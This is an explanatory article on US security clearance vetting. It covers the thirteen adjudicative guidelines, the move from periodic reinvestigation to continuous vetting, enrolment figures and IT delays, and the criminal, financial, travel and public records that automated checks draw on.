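# Continuous vetting of US security clearance holders and what it would mean for researchers on a government AI project

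## What is a security clearance, and who decides on it?

A security clearance is a finding by the United States government that it can trust a person with classified information. Soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors hold clearances, and many jobs in defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons work require one. For decades, the government reinvestigated each holder every five or ten years. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, it instead runs automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and public records for as long as the person holds a position of trust. Officials call this continuous vetting. Researchers who joined a classified government AI project would undergo the same checks.

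Security clearances are one part of personnel vetting. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the congressional audit agency), divides vetting into three decisions: whether a person is eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive position, whether they are suitable for government work at all, and whether they may use an agency's buildings and computer systems. Most of what follows concerns the first.

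### Eligibility, access and levels

Officially, a security clearance means that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Eligibility alone does not give access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, lists three conditions for access: the government has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarine reactors is therefore not entitled to read Top Secret files about satellites.

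The levels are based on the harm that a leak could reasonably cause. A leak of Confidential information could damage national security, a leak of Secret information could do serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". Sensitive Compartmented Information, often mistaken for a fourth level, is material at these levels that agencies keep in separate compartments. It mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and Top Secret holders gain access to each compartment separately.

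The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, calls its clearances L and Q. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) describes new investigative tiers that group L access with Confidential and Secret, and Q access with Top Secret and compartmented information. The department once had its own guidelines for deciding who could handle classified matter and special nuclear material, but it has since replaced them with the government-wide ones.

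Adjudicators apply the same criteria to people in sensitive positions who have no access to classified information. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) is a directive that the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent, and it binds the whole executive branch. It defines a sensitive position as any post whose holder could do material harm to national security, with or without access to classified information. The directive treats the risk from people in these positions as equal to the risk from people with access.

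People can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them for a job that requires one, usually after a conditional job offer. Access ends when the job does, but eligibility remains on record for a period, which makes the person cheaper and quicker for the next cleared employer to hire. The directive covers subcontractors, grantees and consultants as well as employees, but not the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges.

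### A first clearance, from form to decision

The applicant first fills out a questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests and drug use, among other things. Agency officials told GAO that people typically take three to ten days to complete it. A replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is only starting to be used. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background investigations, introduced it in April 2026 for the updates that people already under vetting file every five years. DCSA collected a little over 300 completed questionnaires between April and June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform, wants the new form used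 for every kind of vetting by September 2027.

Along with the questionnaire, applicants sign releases that let investigators obtain records from employers, schools, lenders and others. Nobody can compel an applicant to sign, but under the directive, applicants and clearance holders who refuse to complete forms or releases, sit for an interview or take an authorised polygraph test normally receive an unfavourable decision.

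The agency then reviews the form and runs quick checks of credit, identity, citizenship and law enforcement databases. If these checks find no problems, it may let the person start work based on a preliminary finding, or grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers in vetting can start before the final decision. The estimate covers all vetting, not just clearances, and only about half of agencies had supplied data for the most recent quarter.

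An investigator then carries out the background investigation, which involves verifying the applicant's answers, collecting records and, if the level of the position requires it, interviewing the applicant and people who know them. The questions focus on gaps and discrepancies. The investigator passes the file to an adjudicator, a trained official who weighs it against the guidelines and decides whether the applicant is eligible. Some agencies add a polygraph, or a medical or psychological examination. If the decision is favourable, the agency enrols the person in continuous vetting.

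The Council reported that in the last three months of 2025, a first Secret clearance took an average of 92 days from start to decision, and a first Top Secret clearance took 205 days. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, so many applicants waited longer.

### The thirteen guidelines

Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the 2017 directive mentioned earlier, contains thirteen guidelines that adjudicators use to decide whether to grant a first clearance and, if questions arise later, whether the holder can keep it.

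| Guideline | An example of what raises concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting a group that uses violence to influence the government |
| B. Foreign influence | A close relative abroad whom a foreign state could use to apply pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Taking a post in a foreign government |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
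| E. Personal conduct | Leaving a relevant fact off the questionnaire on purpose |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns or wealth with no visible source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Driving while drunk |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Any illegal drug use while holding a clearance |
| I. Psychological conditions | Abandoning treatment for a condition that may impair judgement |
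| J. Criminal conduct | A conviction for theft |
| K. Handling protected information | Taking classified papers home |
| L. Outside activities | Paid work on the side for a foreign company |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission |

Guideline E, the broadest, covers dishonesty and rule-breaking in general, including releasing an employer's proprietary information. It also lets an adjudicator combine several lesser matters that would not be enough to disqualify someone under any other guideline.

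None of the examples in the table settles a case by itself. For each guideline, the directive lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that can mitigate it, meaning reduce or remove it. Two applicants might have the same unpaid debt. One fell behind after losing a job, contacted the creditors and has kept to a repayment plan, all of which counts as mitigation under guideline F. The other ran up the debt gambling and concealed it, and the directive lists the gambling debt and the concealment as separate concerns. Past drug use can also be mitigated if the person has stopped, no longer associates with the people they used drugs with, and signs a statement accepting that any further use is grounds for losing the clearance. A foreign relative matters less if the applicant has deep, long-standing ties to the United States.

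Adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information together, an approach they call the whole-person concept. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the person was, what the motive was, whether anyone could use the conduct to coerce them, and how likely it is to recur. When a problem comes to light about a current clearance holder, adjudicators also consider whether the holder reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help.

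Eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and adjudicators have to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. Concerns under one guideline can be enough for a refusal, even without a recent incident or a pattern. But adjudicators may not draw a negative inference from mental health counseling alone, or act against an applicant solely on the technical reading of a polygraph. An agency can also grant approval with a warning about future incidents, or with an exception, which means it accepts a known risk and takes measures to manage it.

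This leaves a lot to judgement. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept an issue that another will not, because each assesses risk against its own mission. The directive names specific concerns, such as debts and arrests, which narrows the grounds on which officials may act, but two careful adjudicators could still read the same file and disagree. The directive creates no right that a person could enforce in court, though separate procedures for review and appeal exist.

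### Who does what

Several bodies share responsibility for security clearances. Under the U.S. Code's *Security Executive Agent* (2019), the Director of National Intelligence, currently Jay Clayton, sets clearance policy for all departments and agencies unless the President designates another officer. The Director issues the guidelines and oversees how agencies investigate and adjudicate, but does not ordinarily decide individual cases.

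The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sets the rules for the other findings, which are whether a person is suitable for federal employment and whether they can hold credentials for entering buildings and systems. The Performance Accountability Council has four leaders. A deputy director of the White House budget office chairs it, and the other three are the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the Director of National Intelligence, and the under secretary for intelligence at the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

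DCSA is part of that department. It conducts about 95% of the government's background investigations, or around 2 million a year according to Czyz, many of them for jobs that don't require a clearance. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency can investigate some or all of their own people. DCSA also runs the largest continuous vetting service and adjudicates for most of the defence workforce, including contractors. Elsewhere, the employing or sponsoring agency usually adjudicates, and it also controls access to particular information.

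A contractor's security officer starts the paperwork, explains the rules and receives reports from cleared staff, but cannot make anyone eligible for a clearance. The company does control the job, and a person has no use for a clearance without a job that requires access.

### How many people hold one

Federal law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a yearly report to Congress that counts clearance holders by level as of 1 October. The figures have become public less often. *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, uses the report for fiscal year 2019, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained through a freedom of information request. According to that report, 4.2 million people across the government were eligible for access to classified information, and 2.9 million of them had it. About 1.3 million of the 4.2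 million held Top Secret clearances. That was still the latest official count available to ClearanceJobs when it published *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

A newer figure is larger but measures something different, so comparing it with the earlier one does not show a trend. ClearanceJobs reported from War Department data that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible and between 2.2 and 2.4 million were in access in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) for the third quarter, that series omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and counts people who have left their posts but remain eligible.

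The data support little more than a rough estimate that several million people are eligible for access to classified information and perhaps half of them use that eligibility. GAO examined how seven agencies had reported their cleared populations in 2024 and found that half of the statistics were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete. Five of the seven agencies had entered different numbers in two fields that should have matched.

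### The periodic reinvestigation

Before continuous vetting, the government repeated a version of the initial investigation at fixed intervals, usually every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. The clearance holder updated the SF-86 and signed new releases, and investigators searched criminal, credit and federal agency records again. For Top Secret holders, they also conducted a new interview and spoke to people who knew the holder at work and at home. They interviewed Secret holders mainly when the records turned up a problem. An adjudicator then applied the guidelines to the new file.

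Between investigations, the government depended largely on what people told it. Clearance holders had to report events such as arrests, serious debts, foreign travel and foreign contacts, as well as worrying behaviour in cleared colleagues. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists a separate directive for holders' reporting duties, number 3 in the series. Someone with a Secret clearance who stopped paying the mortgage in the second year and didn't report it could in principle go another eight years before an investigator pulled a credit report, unless someone else reported the problem. Honesty counted in a holder's favour under the guidelines, but reporting a problem also alerted the people who could take the clearance away.

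Gaps of this length were one reason for the change to continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The old format remains available mainly for following up serious issues found through continuous vetting, until the new investigative products are ready.

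## How did continuous vetting replace periodic reinvestigation?

The move from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting began with a presidential order in 2008 and ended, for most clearance holders, when DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations in June 2026. For much of that time, automated checks ran alongside reinvestigations and covered only part of the cleared workforce. Two security failures in 2013 built support for the checks, and a backlog of investigations later gave agencies a reason to rely on them.

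### Continuous evaluation, the first version

In June 2008, President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13467, which defined continuous evaluation as reviewing a person's background at any time while they are eligible for access to classified information. The review could include new checks of government and commercial databases. The order made all clearance holders subject to continuous evaluation but left the Director of National Intelligence to set the standards, including how often the checks would run.

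The order did not create a working system, and for five years little changed for most clearance holders. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency with a Top Secret clearance, gave journalists a large collection of classified files. That September, Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard.

Alexis's case was a stronger argument for automated checks than Snowden's. The Navy had cleared Alexis in 2008, and he was not due for reinvestigation for years. Police arrested him later in 2008 and again in 2010, and weeks before the shooting he told officers in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. Regular searches of police records could have alerted a security official to the arrests. Snowden had no publicly known history of debts or arrests, and he took the files from classified networks, which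 credit and criminal record checks do not cover.

Official reviews of the Navy Yard shooting recommended continuous evaluation, and the Defense Department started a pilot in 2014 with about 100,000 people. The rest of the government moved slowly. In November 2017, nine years after the order, GAO was still calling for plans to implement and oversee the programme.

### The 2015 breach and the backlog

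In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, discovered two intrusions into its computer systems. They compromised sensitive information, including vetting files, on over 22 million federal employees and contractor staff, according to Czyz. The files covered debts, drug use and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service could use to pressure someone. In 2016, President Obama made the Defense Department responsible for the IT behind personnel vetting, and the department began work that year on a replacement system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS).

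Meanwhile, the backlog of investigations was growing. In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management had ended its contracts with USIS, which did much of its fieldwork, and it struggled to replace the lost capacity. By April 2018, the backlog had reached about 725,000 cases, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), which surveyed agencies and contractors about the reform. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker recalled that a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average at the worst point. The same investigators handled first investigations and reinvestigations, so reinvestigating someone with a clean record could delay a new applicant.

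The Defense Department used automated checks to reduce the backlog. In 2018, it began screening the questionnaires that clearance holders submitted for reinvestigation. If a questionnaire raised no serious concern, the department could enrol the person in continuous evaluation and defer the reinvestigation. Automated checks were therefore starting to take the place of reinvestigations before the government had formally decided that they should. By 2024, the backlog had fallen to a steady level of about 200,000 cases.

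### From supplement to replacement

Executive Order 13764, which Obama signed in January 2017, amended the 2008 order and added a broader term, continuous vetting. This means reviewing a person's background at any time to determine whether they still meet the requirements that apply to them. The term also covers government workers without clearances, including people who only need a pass to enter a building. Continuous evaluation remained the name for automated record checks on people with clearances or in sensitive positions.

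A year later, the Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 6, which set government-wide rules for continuous evaluation, including protections for the people checked. Under this directive, the checks supplemented reinvestigations, so a Top Secret holder could undergo automated checks all year and still face a full reinvestigation in the fifth year.

The leaders of the Performance Accountability Council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 in March 2018, two months after the directive took effect. They wanted to onboard new staff faster, let people move between agencies more easily, and learn sooner about problems in the existing workforce. The reform made automated checks the main way to monitor people after their first investigation. GAO describes continuous vetting as combining these checks with information agencies hold about their own staff and some investigative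 work at set times or after particular events.

In 2019, President Trump ordered most background investigations moved from the Office of Personnel Management to the Defense Department. The department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) took them over that October. A year later, it also took over the IT systems used for vetting, both the older ones and the new National Background Investigation Services (NBIS).

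In October 2021, DCSA announced that it had enrolled the Defense Department's entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors, in continuous vetting. Other agencies enrolled their own people, and by January 2025 the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), an official account of the reform under the Biden administration, claimed "complete enrollment of the national security workforce". That workforce includes people in sensitive positions as well as clearance holders.

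### Stages 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

Enrolment can mean different things, because the government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages. They have version numbers, like software:

| Stage | What it adds | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | A first, limited set of checks | A shrinking share of public trust staff |
| 1.5 | A more comprehensive service than 1.25 | National security staff and most enrolled public trust staff |
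| 2.0 | The full service, which needs new functions in NBIS | Nobody yet; national security staff are due to move in fiscal year 2028 |

The Performance Accountability Council's progress reports do not itemise the checks at each stage. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post by the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, says that higher stages draw on more data sources, but it does not list the sources because the published accounts contradict each other. The government has ended routine reinvestigations while the service that replaces them is still at its middle stage.

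### The end of the reinvestigation

Reinvestigations had nearly disappeared before DCSA withdrew them. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the three months to June 2026. DCSA will still finish those that agencies ordered before the cut-off at the end of that month.

Clearance holders still have to fill out a questionnaire. In May 2026, DCSA (2026) told contractors that all their national security staff, whatever their level of eligibility, must submit an updated one within five years of their last. Someone with a Secret clearance, who used to face a reinvestigation about every ten years, now has to update the form twice as often.

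For Top Secret holders, the larger change is the loss of routine interviews. Investigators used to interview holders and people who knew them even if nothing in the records looked wrong. Continuous vetting relies more on records to show when a closer look is needed. This saves a lot of time, but investigators may no longer ask colleagues whether they have noticed anything worrying. A colleague then has to come forward, or the problem has to appear in another source.

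Continuous vetting still requires investigators, because DCSA may have to open a new inquiry when an alert raises an issue that records alone cannot settle. The number of these follow-up cases pending at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Council. That is far below the 2018 backlog, but the cases take up investigators' time that could go to first clearances, as reinvestigations did.

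### How far the rollout has got

The Performance Accountability Council's latest quarterly report covers April to June 2026, the third quarter of the fiscal year. It tracks enrolment for everyone the reform is meant to cover, and separately for non-sensitive public trust staff, whose misconduct could damage public trust in the government but would not affect national security.

| Quarter | Whole target population enrolled | Non-sensitive public trust staff enrolled |
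|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 72% | 27% |
| October to December 2025 | 74% | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 74% | 35% |
| April to June 2026 | 78% | 54% |

The 78% figure covers public trust staff and workers in low-risk jobs as well as clearance holders, so it does not mean that 22% of clearance holders are unenrolled. Agencies won't start enrolling the low-risk workers until the summer of 2027. If the claim about national security staff is right, the other two groups account for the whole shortfall.

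Enrolling public trust staff has taken longer than planned. Agencies began moving them into continuous vetting in fiscal year 2024, and in January 2025 DCSA announced that 23 agencies had completed onboarding (Jamison, 2025, *DSCA Completes Round of CV Enrollment for NSPT Workforce*). But by March 2025 only about 53,700 people in this group were enrolled, according to GAO. The Council had hoped to enrol all of them by September 2025. In its main report, it now expects to have most of them enrolled by the end of 2026, while its supplementary figures give the end of 2027 for full enrolment.

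The Council has asked agencies to recount their public trust staff after recent cuts to the federal workforce, and it expects the total to fall. Some of the future increase in the percentage enrolled may therefore come from the lower total rather than from new enrolments. The Department of Homeland Security has also agreed to speed up its enrolment, which would increase the number of people enrolled.

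The Council rated its progress on risk management as "Poor", which on its scale means falling significantly short of performance targets or delivery milestones. It rated its progress on its three other goals (speed, waste and the experience of people being vetted) as "Fair". The "Poor" rating reflects both the enrolment gap and delays in improving continuous vetting. The Council plans to offer continuous vetting to low-risk staff by September 2027 and to have everyone enrolled by September 2028.

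### Is every clearance holder really under continuous vetting?

Officials say that all national security staff are enrolled in continuous vetting, but they may not all undergo the same checks. At a House hearing in June 2024, Representative William Timmons asked David Cattler, then the director of DCSA, whether every service member, civilian and contractor with a clearance was subject to continuous vetting. Cattler replied that they were enrolled, but that the vetting was limited and depended on how long they had been cleared and the kind of position they held, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem*.

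Similarly, GAO reported in May 2025 that the director of DCSA had confirmed that "not all enrolled personnel are being continuously vetted". The remark appears in a note about public trust staff, so it may apply only to them. Still, it shows that the government can count a person as enrolled before the checks on that person are running.

Most cleared contractors spent years under continuous vetting without Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an agency when someone whose fingerprints are on file is arrested or has other new criminal history. DCSA had counted its cleared contractors as enrolled in continuous vetting since 2021, but it did not announce that it was extending Rap Back to the wider contractor workforce until February 2026, after a pilot with a few early adopters (DCSA, 2026). Other criminal record checks could still have picked up an arrest, though perhaps later.

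*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that about 948,000 contractor staff were enrolled in continuous vetting with DCSA. That was roughly a quarter of all enrollees, which implies a total of around 3.8 million people. The Department of Energy reported that nearly 121,000 of its cleared staff were enrolled, some through its own systems and some through DCSA's.

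The official claim and the doubts can both be true. Nearly all clearance holders are probably enrolled, but the number of sources checked has varied between groups and over time, and the fullest version of the service does not exist yet.

### The late IT system

NBIS is supposed to support every phase of vetting, from the applicant's questionnaire to continuous checks. The Defense Department planned to have it fully working in 2019. After that date passed, DCSA aimed to deliver the initial functions by the end of fiscal year 2023 and shut down the old systems a year later. It missed those targets too and paused the programme in early 2024.

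DCSA then gave up on building entirely new infrastructure. It is now moving the data from the old systems to the cloud and modernising their code. Czyz reports that the agency expects to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027 and retire the old infrastructure in fiscal year 2028.

The department spent $2.4 billion between fiscal years 2017 and 2024, about $1.1 billion to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, an estimate GAO considers reliable, unlike the previous one. At a February 2026 House Oversight Committee hearing, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Czyz testified that the combined $4.6 billion was double DCSA's earlier projection.

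Because of the NBIS delays, agencies have had to enrol people in the older systems, and a third of those that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their move to continuous vetting. One agency told GAO that it spent months preparing for a new case adjudication system before learning that DCSA would cancel it. DCSA has owned the older systems since 2020, but they remain on the network of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that suffered the 2015 breach.

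Enrolling more people also produces more alerts, which officials have to review. The Council wants NBIS to settle low-risk cases automatically so that adjudicators can spend their time on difficult ones. A service called eVetting already does some of this. The Council wants 68 agencies to use it, but only 39 of them had adopted it by June 2026.

NBIS has also delayed the whole reform. The Council first planned to complete Trusted Workforce 2.0 by the end of fiscal year 2026 and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2028. At least 46% of the milestones that depend on NBIS slipped between April 2025 and January 2026, according to Czyz.

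Justin Overbaugh, then the acting head of DCSA, admitted to the House Oversight Committee that earlier assurances to Congress had been "too optimistic". He blamed a failure to connect the people building the technology with the people who would use it, and said a new group now brings them together. The department has since appointed a permanent director, Joseph Tonon, who has worked in defence policy and cloud technology.

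GAO still doubts the schedule. It found that DCSA had not identified the critical path (the chain of tasks in which any delay would postpone completion) or analysed which risks were most likely to cause delays. NBIS officials replied that they build the software in small steps and adjust as they go, and that a fixed critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work. Their approach may be sensible for software, but it gives outsiders little basis for trusting a completion date. The Council expects national security staff to reach stage 2.0 within a year of the current deadline for NBIS development, and NBIS has missed earlier deadlines by much more than a year.

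## Which records are checked?

Continuous vetting draws on seven categories of records: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and clearance eligibility. The list comes from *Continuous Vetting*, DCSA's outline of its service. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had already published the same seven in its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2020).

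DCSA phased in the seven categories of records. When it finished enrolling the Defense Department's cleared workforce in 2021, it was checking only criminal activity, terrorism and eligibility. A year later it was adding the other four, and about 2 million people were already in the expanded service, according to Federal News Network.

### Matching a person to a record

*Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), an ODNI privacy notice, lists the identifying data that the agency's own checking system holds on each person: current and former names, date and place of birth, Social Security number, gender, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and passport details. Software compares these with government and commercial databases to find records about the person. It alerts security officials if a record meets preset rules, such as a debt above a certain amount.

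Matches can be wrong, for instance if two people share a name and birthday. ODNI therefore treats a match as a lead, and officials must verify that the record belongs to the right person before acting on it.

DCSA can pull records at any time while a person is eligible, but it doesn't necessarily check every source every day. The table shows what is known about the speed of each check. The last column lists the adjudicative guidelines most likely to apply.

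| Category | Who holds the records | How fast an alert can arrive | An event that could raise one | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Department of Homeland Security | Unclear | The person's details match a watchlist entry | A, J |
| Foreign travel | Department of Homeland Security | Unclear | A flight abroad that the person did not report | B, C, E |
| Suspicious financial activity | Treasury Department | Weeks, as banks have 30 days to report | A transfer that a bank finds out of character | F, J |
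| Criminal activity | FBI, police and other law enforcement bodies | A few days or less | An arrest | J, and G or H if alcohol or drugs are involved |
| Credit | Credit bureaus | Unclear | A seriously overdue debt | F |
| Public records | Courts and public offices, through data companies | Within 24 hours, under DCSA's plans | A lawsuit or tax lien | F, J |
| Eligibility | Federal clearance databases | Unclear | Another agency suspends the person's clearance | Whichever the other agency applied |

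The Department of Homeland Security supplies the terrorism watchlists and the travel data, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *What is DCSA's Mirador IT System and What Does it Check*. DCSA built the Mirador system for continuous evaluation and kept using it for continuous vetting. The travel data include outbound and inbound flights, so officials can compare a person's trips with the ones they reported, but flight records can't show whom the person met abroad.

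Credit bureaus supply reports on loans and repayments. DCSA's *Request for Information // Credit History*, which describes what the agency wants from suppliers for background investigations, covers creditors, overdue amounts, debts in collection, income, civil judgments, tax liens and bankruptcies. The automated checks count as "soft inquiries", which do not lower a person's credit score. A bureau may notify the person that the government has checked their credit report.

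Public records come from companies that collect them from courts and other offices. In March 2026, DCSA gave LexisNexis Special Services a task order worth about $10.9 million for public records and a subscription to its alert service, according to the contract database HigherGov. The work could run until March 2028. A civil case can raise an alert whether the clearance holder sued or was sued.

In June 2026, DCSA asked companies about a future service covering roughly 5 million people, according to Govly's *DCSA Seeks Public Records Data Service for Continuous Vetting* (2026). *DCSA Public Records Data Service*, another copy of the request, contains the 24-hour target shown in the table. That target is a draft requirement and is little guide to how fast the present service is. The request also covers more people than DCSA appears to have enrolled, perhaps because the agency wants room for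 growth.

The eligibility check covers the government's own records of a person's clearance status. It matters most for people who work for more than one agency or move between them. If one agency suspends a contractor's clearance, another agency that relies on the same person needs to know.

### Arrests and the FBI's Rap Back service

Before Rap Back, DCSA could learn about many arrests by searching criminal records by name and other personal details. Heather Green, a senior DCSA official, said in 2024 that an analyst would see a Friday arrest on the dashboard on Monday morning, but that the data source was not yet biometric, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

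Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back, uses fingerprints instead. It works in five steps:

1. The person gives fingerprints for a background investigation, and the FBI keeps the images.
2. DCSA and the FBI enrol the person in Rap Back.
3. Police later arrest the person, take fingerprints and send them to the FBI.
4. The FBI's system compares the new prints with those on file and finds a match.
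5. The FBI notifies DCSA, which passes the notice to the security office responsible for the person.

The last step follows the procedure at the Interior Department, as described by its Interior Business Center. Other agencies may divide the work differently.

Fingerprints reduce the risk of confusing two people with similar names, and they still work if the person has changed their name or gives the police a false one. However, Rap Back depends on the police taking prints and sending them in, so it has nothing to match when an officer issues a summons without fingerprinting the person.

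Besides an arrest, a new submission of fingerprints can also trigger a notice, according to ClearanceJobs. SAIC (2026), a large defence contractor, told its staff that the service covers changes to "criminal or civil records". "Civil" probably refers to fingerprints taken for purposes such as a licence or a job application, since lawsuits don't involve fingerprints.

The extension to contractors that DCSA announced in February 2026 has three phases, based on who holds a person's fingerprints. The first began on 1 April and covers people whose prints DCSA has held since May 2018 or later. The second will cover people whose prints have been on file with the FBI since June 2010 or later. People with no prints on file come last, on a date DCSA has not yet set, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting.

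Most contractor staff don't have to do anything to be enrolled in Rap Back. Employers must give them the FBI's notices about the use of their fingerprints, but nobody has to sign anything. SAIC told its employees that enrolment was mandatory, that they had already given permission when they applied for their clearances, and that it aimed to finish enrolling them by the end of 2027. Many cleared contractors may therefore not be enrolled for another year or more.

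Some people without clearances were supposed to join Rap Back much earlier. *Trusted Workforce (TW) 2.0 and Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back*, a notice from the General Services Administration, gave agencies until September 2023 to enrol all their low-risk and public trust staff. The deadline didn't cover the other checks in continuous vetting.

### How a bank's report can reach a vetting office

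The Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law against money laundering, requires US banks to report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department bureau. FinCEN receives about 88,000 records a day. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) describes two kinds of report that matter for clearance holders.

Banks automatically file a currency transaction report when a customer deals in more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether in one transaction or several. They also file a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction above $5,000 may be illegal or is otherwise suspicious. For money service businesses, such as firms that transfer cash, the threshold for suspicious activity reports is $2,000.

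FinCEN shares the reports with other agencies in two main ways. Officials at an approved agency can search the database through an online portal, or FinCEN can give the agency a copy of the data to load into its own systems. In 2019, about 450 agencies had access to the portal and 11 received bulk copies. It's unclear which method DCSA uses. A bulk copy would make it easier to check millions of clearance holders against new reports automatically.

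ClearanceJobsBlog's *Unreported Income or Large Transfers Raise Flags for Clearance Holders* gives the example of a clearance holder who withdraws $60,000 from a retirement plan to pay for home improvements and a pool. The bank reports the transfer, FinCEN's system identifies the customer as someone under continuous evaluation, and the agency that granted the clearance receives a notice. If the person has already told their security officer, the review is quick. Otherwise, officials ask for an explanation.

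The example is useful, but it wrongly assumes that banks must report every transfer above a certain amount. The $10,000 rule covers only cash. A bank would normally tell FinCEN about an electronic transfer from a retirement plan only if someone at the bank found it suspicious.

Banks can find quite ordinary activity suspicious. Sean Bigley, a former investigator who later defended clearance holders, wrote for ClearanceJobs that reports often concern gamblers, small business owners and people with connections abroad. A payment may look odd only because it is unusual for that customer. According to Bigley, a truthful and credible explanation usually resolves the matter.

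Bigley also says that in a normal background investigation, officials see what the bank reported but do not look into a person's bank accounts or go through their card purchases. A separate counterintelligence or criminal inquiry can go further.

People can't easily find out whether a bank has reported them. The National Archives' *CUI Category*, a guide to sensitive government information, notes that these reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Bigley recalls that people were astonished when investigators asked about their transactions from years earlier.

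### What people must report themselves

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 requires clearance holders and people in sensitive positions to report events such as arrests, debts and foreign travel. Agencies can add their own requirements, and people with access to compartmented intelligence must also follow a separate standard. Automated checks did not change these duties, according to ODNI's 2020 answers.

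Many of these events will also appear in a database. An arrest may produce a Rap Back notice, a missed loan payment appears on a credit report, and a flight abroad appears in travel data. The person's own report can then explain what happened, and officials can compare that explanation with the record. Green told the Defense Department's news service that DCSA would rather hear about an incident from the person before the alert arrives.

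Other events may leave no record in any of the seven categories. A clearance holder might become close to a foreign diplomat who lives in the same city, or a stranger at a conference might ask odd questions about their work. ODNI's *SEAD 3 Toolkit*, a set of training materials for the directive, includes posters warning that foreign intelligence services approach employees in person and through social media. Automated checks do little to detect such contacts, so the government still depends on people to report them.

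The five-yearly questionnaire also helps the automated checks. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that DCSA wants current personal information for those checks and for finding people when investigators need to speak to them. Without an update, someone who has moved, married or changed their name may be harder to match to a new record. The form also asks about things that no database reliably contains, such as relatives abroad and drug use.

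Contractors may sometimes have to submit the form early. Intelligence agencies do not always accept each other's continuous vetting, and if an employer cannot confirm in DCSA's database that someone is enrolled, it may need to send a new questionnaire.

### Public social media

Security Executive Agent Directive 5 allows officials to collect publicly available social media information during background investigations and when they decide on a clearance. This permission does not cover posts that a person shares only with friends.

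The directive allows these checks but does not make them part of the automated ones. In 2020, ODNI said that continuous evaluation included some public electronic information but not social media. Nextgov's *DOD Now Continuously Monitoring Clearance Holders' Credit and Criminal Records* reported in 2021 that the Defense Department's programme included checks of public posts. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* covered the same announcement but reported that William Lietzau, then the director of DCSA, listed social media among the sources yet to be added. Lietzau ran the programme and ODNI set the policy, so Nextgov probably described a plan as if it were already in place.

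DCSA has since moved towards wider use. It set up a branch for public electronic information in 2023 and the following year asked suppliers for a commercial tool that can find posts, shared posts, images, videos, comments and "likes" (*Publicly Available Electronic Information checks*, 2024). The standards for Trusted Workforce 2.0 require a check of such information in moderate and high-tier investigations.

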